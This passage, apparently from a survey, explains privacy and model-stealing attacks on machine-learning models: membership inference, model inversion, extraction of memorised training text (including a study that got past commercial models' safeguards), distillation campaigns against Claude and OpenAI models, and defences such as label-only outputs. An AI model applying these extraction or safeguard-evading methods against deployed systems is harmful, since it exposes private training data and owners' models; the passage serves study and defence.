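Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, removed the requirements one at a time. First, they showed that a single shadow model does about as well as ten. They then trained the shadow model on data from a different field. This works because their attack model takes only the target's three highest scores, in order, as input, so the shadow model and the target can have different classes. Using a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, the attack identified training images of a CIFAR-100 classifier with 94% precision and 93% recall. Both figures were 95% when the shadow model was trained on images from the same distribution as the target's training data.

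Their simplest attack needs no shadow model. It flags a record if the target model's highest score for it is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker sends 1,000 random inputs, which stand in for non-members, and notes the score that only the top 10% exceed. This worked well on CIFAR-100 but poorly on one of the purchase datasets. The researchers couldn't use it on census records or news posts, where they had no obvious range to draw random values from.

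The good results come from models that are easy to attack. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right about only 22% of new images, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on training images. A gap that wide makes members easy to identify by almost any measure. On a census model with a gap of 2 points, even the attack with data from the right distribution did no better than guessing. An attacker without similar data can therefore succeed against a badly overfitted model, but few companies would sell a model that overfits so badly.

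### Judging each record by its own standard

Carlini and colleagues designed an attack for better-trained models, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). It allows for the fact that some records are easier than others. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it, and notes each one's score $p$ for the correct class. They rescale the scores with

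$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which makes them roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, then divides the height of the first by the height of the second at the target's own rescaled score.

Suppose the target gives a photograph of an unusual warbler and one of an ordinary sparrow the same score, 0.995, which rescales to 5.3. For the warbler, shadow models trained on the photograph have an average rescaled score of 6, and the others average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target's score is then about 11 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set as if it wasn't. For the sparrow, the averages are 5.5 and 5, so the ratio is about 1 and the same score gives almost no evidence of membership.

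Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack should be judged by how many members it finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. They measure the share of members it flags (the true-positive rate) when it flags 0.1% of non-members (the false-positive rate). At that false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members, Shokri and colleagues' method found 0.3%, and the loss threshold found none.

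In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues found that the attack does not need the target's training records, but that it works less well when the attacker's data comes from a slightly different distribution. They first trained the target and the shadow models on pictures from CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The attack worked equally well whether or not the shadow models' pictures overlapped with the target's. When the target used only CIFAR-10 and the shadow models used only the ImageNet pictures, the attack found fewer members at low false-positive rates.

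LiRA also needs many shadow models, ideally 64 or more. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, get by with one or two by comparing the record with other records. For the photograph $x$, they divide the target's score by the average score from the reference models, which are their shadow models. They do the same for many other photographs $z$ from the population, and compute the share that $x$ beats:

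$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \Pr_z\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)\,/\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(z)\,/\,p_{\text{ref}}(z)} \ge \gamma\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is at least 1. If the target scores a photograph at 0.9 and the reference models average 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. If 97% of the other photographs have lower ratios, the photograph's score is 0.97 for $\gamma = 1$.

With one reference model on CIFAR-10, this attack had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for a version of LiRA that trains no models on the record in question. (AUROC here is the chance that the attack ranks a member above a non-member.) The attack can work with few reference models, but it still needs comparison records. In a test with 254 reference models, the AUROC was 0.59 with 25 comparison records and 0.68 with 2,500. A later variant in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) depends less on the number of comparison records.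 When Zarifzadeh and colleagues trained the reference models on a different dataset from the target's, every attack they tested got worse, though theirs still performed best.

### When a flagged record is a false alarm

Most of these tests use equal numbers of members and non-members. In practice, members are usually rare. If a share $\pi$ of the candidate records are members, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}},$$

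where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 bird photographs from the web, of which the company used 1,000. An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 100 of the members and 99 of the 99,000 others. A flagged photograph is therefore a member only about half the time. If half of the candidates had been members, the same attack would have had a precision of 99%.

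The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the rate is really 1%, the attack flags 990 non-members, and only about 9% of the flagged photographs are members. To keep the rate at 0.1%, the attacker has to know how the target scores non-members, and the only direct way to find out is to query it with some. If about 3,000 non-members produce no false alarms, the attacker can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. These photographs must also resemble the company's own, because blurrier photographs or ones of rarer birds would get different scores for reasons unrelated to training. An attacker who doesn't know which photographs the company used can't easily find similar ones that it didn't use.

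The attacker can instead set the threshold using their shadow models, since they know which examples those models were not trained on. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested how well such a threshold works on the target. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models and data from the right distribution, but also trained the targets more carefully than most earlier studies had. The table shows how much the more careful training alone weakened LiRA on CIFAR-10, with ideal thresholds. The loss ratio is the average loss on new images divided by the average loss on training images.

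| How the owner trained the target | Loss ratio | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 71 | 10.3% |
| With more measures against overfitting | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The more careful training also made the models slightly more accurate, so an owner has good reason to do it anyway.

The researchers then set thresholds on the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The actual rate averaged 0.033% across the targets in the table's middle row, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. A spread so much larger than the average suggests that most targets produced few false alarms and some produced a great many. The average precision was 91% if one candidate in ten was a member and 67% if one in a hundred was. An attacker who doesn't have the training data can't tell whether their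 target is one that produces many false alarms. An attacker who also lacks similar data for the shadow models would probably do worse.

Near-duplicates cause further false alarms. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. If the photographer took two pictures of the same sparrow a second apart and the company used one, an attack may flag both. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer an add-on that limits the expected share of false discoveries from existing attacks. They say this limit is very hard to guarantee, partly because the underlying distribution is usually unknown.

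### Detecting dates instead of membership

Researchers who tested membership inference on large language models had the same trouble finding non-members. Companies rarely publish their training data, but they often state a cutoff date. Many studies therefore treated older text as members and text written after the cutoff as non-members, and reported an AUROC of about 0.8.

Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, showed that such results may have nothing to do with the model. They trained a simple classifier that counts the words in a text and never queries the language model. On every available dataset built in this way, the classifier separated members from non-members significantly better than chance. For WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages, the most useful words were mostly years. A passage that mentions February 2023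 can't be from 2016, so the classifier can tell newer passages from older ones without using the language model's loss.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better datasets wouldn't be enough to prove in court that a model was trained on a particular text. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the model would look equally suspicious if its developer had trained it without that text. Measuring this rate would require retraining the model many times without the text, which is impossible for an outsider and very expensive even for the developer. Testing the existing model on other texts doesn't measure it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all models would have a low loss without training on it, while every comparison text has a high loss. The accuser would measure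 a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50%.

Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve this either, because the model may have trained on other people's quotations or discussions of the published version.

The photographer could avoid the problem by preparing before publication. In one of Zhang and colleagues' proposals, a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it, and later ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the article or on anything else that depends on the number, the true number is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 1,000 with the lowest loss. This works without knowing the training data because the publisher created the non-members, but it can't help with data that is already public.

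Researchers can test attacks on models whose training data is public. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use models with up to 7 billion parameters, in versions that the developers saved partway through training. Text that a model had processed by then counts as members, and text that it processed later counts as non-members. Both come from the same distribution, so an attack can't tell them apart by date or topic. An attacker facing a commercial model has no such test set.

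### Tests on larger language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks on language models fail because attackers lack the compute to train reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on public web text and ran the LiRA attack with 128 reference models each time. The reference models' training data came from the same pool as the target's.

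When Hayes and colleagues trained the targets in the usual way, with one pass through the data, LiRA did only slightly better than guessing. Its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across six model sizes, with no steady trend. Overtraining helped the attacker, raising the AUROC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial ones. But hardly any attacker could train 128 copies of a commercial model on data from the right distribution, and Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting.

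Attacks on fine-tuned models work much better if the attacker has the model from before fine-tuning. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. The attack hides the words that are hardest for the earlier model to predict and checks how much better the fine-tuned model predicts them. Without the earlier model, the average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.94 to 0.64 for the other.

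The earlier model replaces the "out" shadow models, since it shows how hard each text is for a model that hasn't trained on the private data. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise needs the earlier model, or a comparable public one, and the probability of each word, but no samples from the training distribution. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes models on any text they like. This gives them unlimited examples of known members and non-members, which they use to train an attack model.

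Such attacks make knowledge of the distribution less important for ranking texts by how likely they are to be training data. But AUROC measures only the ranking. To choose a threshold for classifying a text as training data, the attacker still needs to know how the target behaves on similar texts that it didn't train on.

### Reconstructing a typical member of a class

Membership inference requires a record to test, whereas model inversion starts with only a class, such as a person in a face recogniser. The attacker searches for an input that the model scores highly for that class, and can use the same queries that produce adversarial examples. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the method from early attacks that used confidence scores to recover recognisable faces to later attacks that need only labels and track how the label changes as the image varies slightly.

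The search result depends on what the class contains. When every training image in a class shows the same person, a typical image of the class resembles that person. Shokri and colleagues inverted a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes are broad categories such as "bird" and "truck". They got unrecognisable smudges that at best vaguely resembled the average picture of the class, and none matched a training image.

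Newer attacks produce sharp pictures because they search among realistic images only. The attacker first trains an image generator $G$ on public photographs, then looks for the input $w$ to the generator that solves

$$\min_w\; -\ln f_y(G(w)) + \lambda\,L_{\text{prior}}(G(w)),$$

where $L_{\text{prior}}$ penalises unrealistic pictures and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. *From Head to Tail* saves queries by first training a substitute for the target and using it to find good starting points.

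In such a picture, the skin, lighting and arrangement of the features all come from the public photographs. The target only helps to choose among the faces the generator can produce. If the public photographs lacked a certain kind of face, the attacker may get the nearest one the generator can produce, and the picture will look just as convincing. A generator trained on public photographs could produce a good house sparrow without any queries to the bird service. To find out what the target contributed, one would have to compare the reconstruction with what the generator produces without the target.

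Success rates don't include that comparison. *PPO-MI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on photographs of celebrities. According to *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025), almost all studies measure accuracy by giving the reconstructions to a second classifier, trained on the same private data, and counting how often it identifies the right person. This can overstate how much the target leaks. The search looks for an image that the target classifies as a certain person, and it may find an adversarial example, which often fools other models trained on the same data. A reconstruction might therefore pass the test without looking like the person. An attacker can't run the test, because training the second classifier requires the private photographs.

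### Extracting memorised text

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, so an attacker can recover actual records. In 2021, a group led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of verbatim passages through queries alone, including rare and sensitive ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises this result and later findings that larger models memorise more and that repeated text is easier to extract.

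The attack has three stages:

1. Have the model generate a large number of texts.
2. Rank them with a membership inference attack. The 2021 study, for example, compared the model's loss on each text with how small the text becomes under ordinary file compression, since any model finds repetitive text easy.
3. Check the highest-ranked texts against known text.

The ranking alone is weak evidence because members are rare among the candidates. Nearly everything a model generates is new, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Hayes and colleagues also tested whether texts that look like members are easy to extract. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most suspicious for one model, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text, computed the probability that it would produce the next 50, and found that texts which look like members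 aren't necessarily easy to extract.

For the easiest of the 713 members, the probability of producing the passage in one attempt was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing it at least once.

That calculation requires the training text, because the researchers have to know how each passage continues. An attacker without the text would see 230,000 different continuations and couldn't tell which one was genuine.

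Researchers studying commercial models deal with this by choosing texts they already have. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got past the safeguards of deployed commercial models and extracted memorised passages on a large scale. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered varying amounts of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all of which date from 2025. They scored each attempt by how much of the book appeared in long matching blocks. An author or publisher can do this too, and has good reason to. Zhang and colleagues consider a long verbatim match sound evidence of training, because a model would hardly ever produce one by chance.

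Even a match can mislead if the text is short or predictable, or if the prompt gives it away. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat any passage it is asked to repeat. In a test of this kind, models reproduced training passages and similar passages they hadn't trained on at essentially the same rate. The paper therefore recommends always measuring both rates. This requires the attacker to know of some text that the model didn't train on, as in membership inference.

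*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) covers two large models whose original training data the researchers couldn't obtain. They fine-tuned the models on text they supplied, then extracted that text. The results show that the method can extract fine-tuning data, but not how much of the original training data it would extract.

An attacker looking for secrets has the hardest time confirming that an output came from the training data. If a model writes a name, a street address and a telephone number, it may have memorised them from a private document or made them up, and the output would look the same either way. The attacker can sometimes check in other ways, for instance by calling the number. A long random string, such as a password, that keeps turning up in response to unrelated prompts is also hard to explain except by memorisation. But the attacker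 may be unable to confirm that an ordinary sentence came from someone's private email without seeing the email.

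## Copying language models from their answers

Someone who wants to copy a language model's abilities, rather than extract its training data, doesn't need to know whether an answer came from that data. A correct solution to a maths problem is equally useful either way. They also avoid the main difficulty of copying the bird service, which is finding inputs that resemble the training data. The useful inputs for a language model are ordinary questions and tasks, which anyone can write, collect from the web or generate with another model.

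Sometimes the copier doesn't have to send the queries. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gathered material for imitating ChatGPT without using OpenAI's API. They found about 50,000 conversations on a website where users share them, 27,000 answers in a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges on public chat servers.

The copier can also start from a free model pretrained on much of the public web. They can test versions of the copy on public tests of maths, science and programming and keep the one that scores best, which an attacker using data-free extraction on an image classifier cannot do.

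### Training a student on a teacher's answers

In distillation, the target is usually called the teacher and the copy the student. The basic method has three steps:

1. Choose prompts that call for the abilities the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, discarding any that fail a check, such as programs that don't run.
3. Train the student to give the saved answers a high probability.

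For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's probability. Suppose the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is 2.30. If training raises the last probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.61. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to distil a model that returns only text.

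A copier who could see the teacher's full output probabilities would learn more from each answer. At every position, they could train the student to match the whole distribution over the vocabulary by minimising the KL divergence, the same loss that MAZE uses for image classifiers. Suppose the teacher's next word is "sparrow" with probability 0.6, "finch" with 0.3 and "bunting" with 0.1. The text shows only one of these words, so the copier would have to sample that position about 230 times to estimate the 0.3 with a standard error of 0.03. Training on text still pushes the student towards the right probabilities, because the average loss over the teacher's answers is lowest when the two models agree, but it takes more answers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that commercial APIs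 don't return the probabilities needed for matching the full distribution.

Another weakness of training on text is that the student practises continuing the teacher's writing, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore has the student write its own answers during training. A second model learns to tell these from the teacher's, and the student is rewarded for answers that the second model scores highly. The paper reports that this consistently works better than plain imitation and that the student rivals its proprietary teacher. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on this method. It uses 192,014 saved answers from GPT-5 Chat and sends the teacher no queries during training, so once a copier has the answers, the teacher's owner can't interrupt the training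 by cutting off access.

The teacher can also score the student's answers. The student attempts a task several times, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A score contains much less information than a full answer, but it applies to the student's own mistakes. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass certain tests, the copier can score the attempts automatically, without a teacher.

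### Style without knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the student models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On automatic tests, however, training on the broad collection of conversations did not improve the students' scores for general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes lowered them. More imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. When asked how two learning algorithms differ, one student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, the same structure ChatGPT had used, but its explanation was wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

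Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. A student model trained on these improved greatly on the test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The ten pairs came from the test's validation set, so the researchers knew what kind of question to ask.

Keeping the training data secret probably still protects knowledge that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. For example, a copier who didn't know that a model had been trained on an unpublished archive of bird surveys would be unlikely to ask enough questions to reproduce what the model had learned from it. Secrecy doesn't protect general skills such as algebra and programming, because a copier would know to ask for them.

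### How much ability transfers

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives copiers more to learn from. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find the best way to distill such models, using teachers that show users their working. The table shows how successive datasets affected the scores, in percent correct, of a student with 7 billion parameters. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond a set of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench a programming test.

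| Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Style can't explain these large gains in ability, since the tests check the answers. The gains also go well beyond what Gudibande and colleagues found, although the comparison is imperfect because the newer students started from a better model and trained on material chosen for these subjects. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the largest dataset contains 850,000 examples in maths, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science.

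Between the last two rows of the table, the dataset grew by only a fifth, but the AIME score rose by almost 15 points because Guha and colleagues had also found better questions and a better teacher. That teacher, QwQ-32B, scores lower on the tests than the alternative, DeepSeek-R1, so a copier can't assume that the strongest model available will produce the best student.

In another set of experiments, the researchers used the same teacher and 31,600 examples each time, and changed only the source of the questions. The student averaged 58.8% on maths tests with one set written by a language model, 58.5% with a set written by people, and 38.6% with a poor set. Across maths, programming and science, the researchers found no clear pattern favouring human or machine-written questions. The choice of questions therefore matters a great deal, but a copier can find a good set by training on several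 and comparing the results on public tests, without knowing anything about the teacher's training data.

Companies often hide the reasoning text of their commercial models, which makes the models harder to copy. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much this text helps in copying a model. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The scores are in percent.

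| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The reasoning helped much more on the easier problems than on the harder ones, where it added only one to five points to what the student learned from questions and answers alone. The untrained student's near-zero scores suggest that it often failed to give its answer in the expected format, so part of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning that format. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

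Measuring what a teacher contributes also requires knowing how well the student would do without it. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes this comparison on long tasks. A student that could consult a stronger model during training, but not during the test, had an average success rate of 59.8%. A student that learned from its own verified successes instead reached 52.1%, so access to the stronger model added 7.7 points. A student that imitated the answers from its consultations reached 55.4%.

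Habits can transfer with far fewer examples. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter student on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using software tools for airline and retail tasks. The student became more like Claude in how its tool calls depended on each other, with similarity rising by 0.27 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Two other similarity measures rose by only 0.05 and 0.08. On some measures, the student also became more like DeepSeek R1, which had supplied none of the examples, so not every resemblance comes from the teacher.

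A student may also learn to write reasoning without learning when to use it. People take longer over harder problems, and language models tend to write more on the problems that take people longer. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that this correlation averaged 0.53 in the models the students started from and was significantly weaker in the students after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The students' reasoning also had little structural similarity to the teacher's. They were therefore poor copies of the teacher, though they didn't necessarily get more answers wrong.

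### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, and politically safe alternatives to sensitive questions |
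| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming tasks that the model carries out by itself, and coordinating tools |

Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders can't check it.

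Other US companies reported similar activity. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini and a memo in which OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was copying American models.

In September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign that sought its models' protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes while working on a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. The company linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot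 but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link.

In the same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and says the six extracted billions of tokens from US models. It calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement".

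### Errors in the advisory's dates

The advisory lists twelve US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Several models on the list came out later, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original V3 or R1.

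The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. Even so, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared after the period in which the distillation allegedly happened, so either the list or the period must be wrong.

The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, because the list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were both available well before R1. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. But the mistake makes it harder to rely on the advisory's other claims about which model contributed to which, since the advisory gives no data for checking them.

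One of those claims is that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert considers this unlikely, and writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because of the timing of the two models. In July, US officials had already accused Moonshot of copying. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

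### How much the copying contributed

The published figures count requests and don't measure how much the companies' models improved. An exchange may contain a useful solution, a grade, a failed attempt or a near-duplicate of another exchange, and Anthropic doesn't know how many of the 16 million exchanges ended up in anyone's training data. Nobody outside the companies can compare a Kimi or MiniMax model with a version trained without Claude's answers. Just Security's article argues for sanctions on the companies but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much any campaign helped.

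Lambert estimates from the counts that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns together totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's dataset for this stage of training had 20 billion. He thinks that much material could meaningfully improve a model, though doing so takes further research because some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse.

Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and he seems right about these exchanges. Guha and colleagues' results show that a dataset of about that size can transform a small model with little reasoning ability, but DeepSeek's models could already reason well, and only some of the exchanges asked for reasoning. Lambert's judgement does not cover any exchanges that Anthropic missed or that went to other companies' models.

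Critics also argue that distillation matters less than it used to. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says that companies mostly use it to give a model a start on a new kind of problem, and that the large gains come afterwards, when the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed that a model can learn without this start by training one version of R1 through reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient. Lambert agrees that distillation matters less now but thinks it can still help a lot in fields where US models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

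Reinforcement learning also needs suitable tasks, and Anthropic says that distillers use its models to generate them. A company could therefore benefit from a US model at this later stage without training on its answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that distillation plausibly has a significant influence on Chinese models and deserves particular attention because it is relatively fixable. On the public evidence, distillation probably saved these companies time and money, but that evidence doesn't support the advisory's claim that it forms the core of their work.

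### The dispute over common practice

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but his article contains no reply from the company.

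Both Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is legitimate. Anthropic says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects that competitors used Claude without permission, against its terms of service and its ban on access from China. In the same post, it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic already supported that policy, so it has an interest in the campaigns looking serious.

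Lambert replies that people outside China have long done much the same. For years, API providers' terms have banned using outputs to build competing models. Academics and small developers in the US used to worry about breaking these terms, but he knows of no action against any of the smaller developers. Beren says that his own employer, the US company Zyphra, also distils from other models because it costs far less than hiring experts. He adds that the large US companies do something similar when they pay doctors, scientists and programmers to write solutions for training. That comparison leaves out consent, since the experts agree to this use of their work and are paid for it.

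Many authors whose books were used to train US models had not given such consent. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to Anthropic's complaint, with commentators pointing to Anthropic's own record. In September 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books to train its models.

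## Defences that rely on the attacker's ignorance

Most defences against copying or probing a model work best against an attacker who can't imitate ordinary customers, and most also make the service worse for those customers. Zhao and colleagues call this trade-off between security and usefulness critical.

### Returning less

The bird company's easiest option is to drop the scores and return only the label, such as "house sparrow". This slows attackers who use small changes in the score to choose their next query. Finding an adversarial example then takes several times as many queries, and recovering a neural network's parameters also takes many more. Returning only the top score is a weaker defence, since it mainly hinders attackers who want a specific wrong label. Rounding scores to four or five decimal places didn't stop Tramèr and colleagues from extracting regression models.

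An attacker who copies the service using suitable photographs hardly needs the scores. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, hiding the scores hurt an attacker with 1% of the training set far more than one with 10%. The defence therefore works best against attackers who know little about the data.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) tested a related defence, Deceptive Perturbation, which distorts the scores but still gives the correct class the highest one. The attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels. When the attacker did this with 50,000 unrelated pictures, the copies were only marginally worse than copies of an undefended model.

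Returning only labels also withholds information from honest customers. A birdwatcher who has photographed something rare wants to know whether the service is 99% or 51% sure. A museum that sends doubtful photographs to an expert can't pick them out from labels alone. Removing a feature that few customers use does less harm to customers, as when OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after researchers had recovered the last layers of language models.

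### False answers to unfamiliar inputs

An attacker without the training data usually sends inputs that don't resemble it. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, Adaptive Misinformation, gives false answers to such inputs and true answers to the rest.

The defence uses the target's highest score, $y_{\max}$, to measure how familiar an input is, because classifiers tend to be more confident about inputs like those they trained on. To widen this difference in confidence, the owner also trains the target to give every class an equal score on unrelated pictures. With 200 species, a photograph of a lorry should get about 0.005 for each.

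A second model, $\hat f$, provides the false answers. Ordinary training lowers $-\ln f_y(x)$, which rewards a high score for the correct class $y$. The owner trains the second model to lower $-\ln(1-\hat f_y(x))$ instead, which rewards a score near zero for the correct class. The service then returns a blend of the two models' answers:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

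Here $\tau$ is the confidence threshold and $\nu$ controls how abruptly the blend changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, so the blend changes almost like a switch. With $\tau = 0.9$, the blend is more than 99.99% true output for a photograph with a top score of 0.91, and more than 99.99% false output for one with a top score of 0.89. Running both models takes less than twice the computation of running the target alone.

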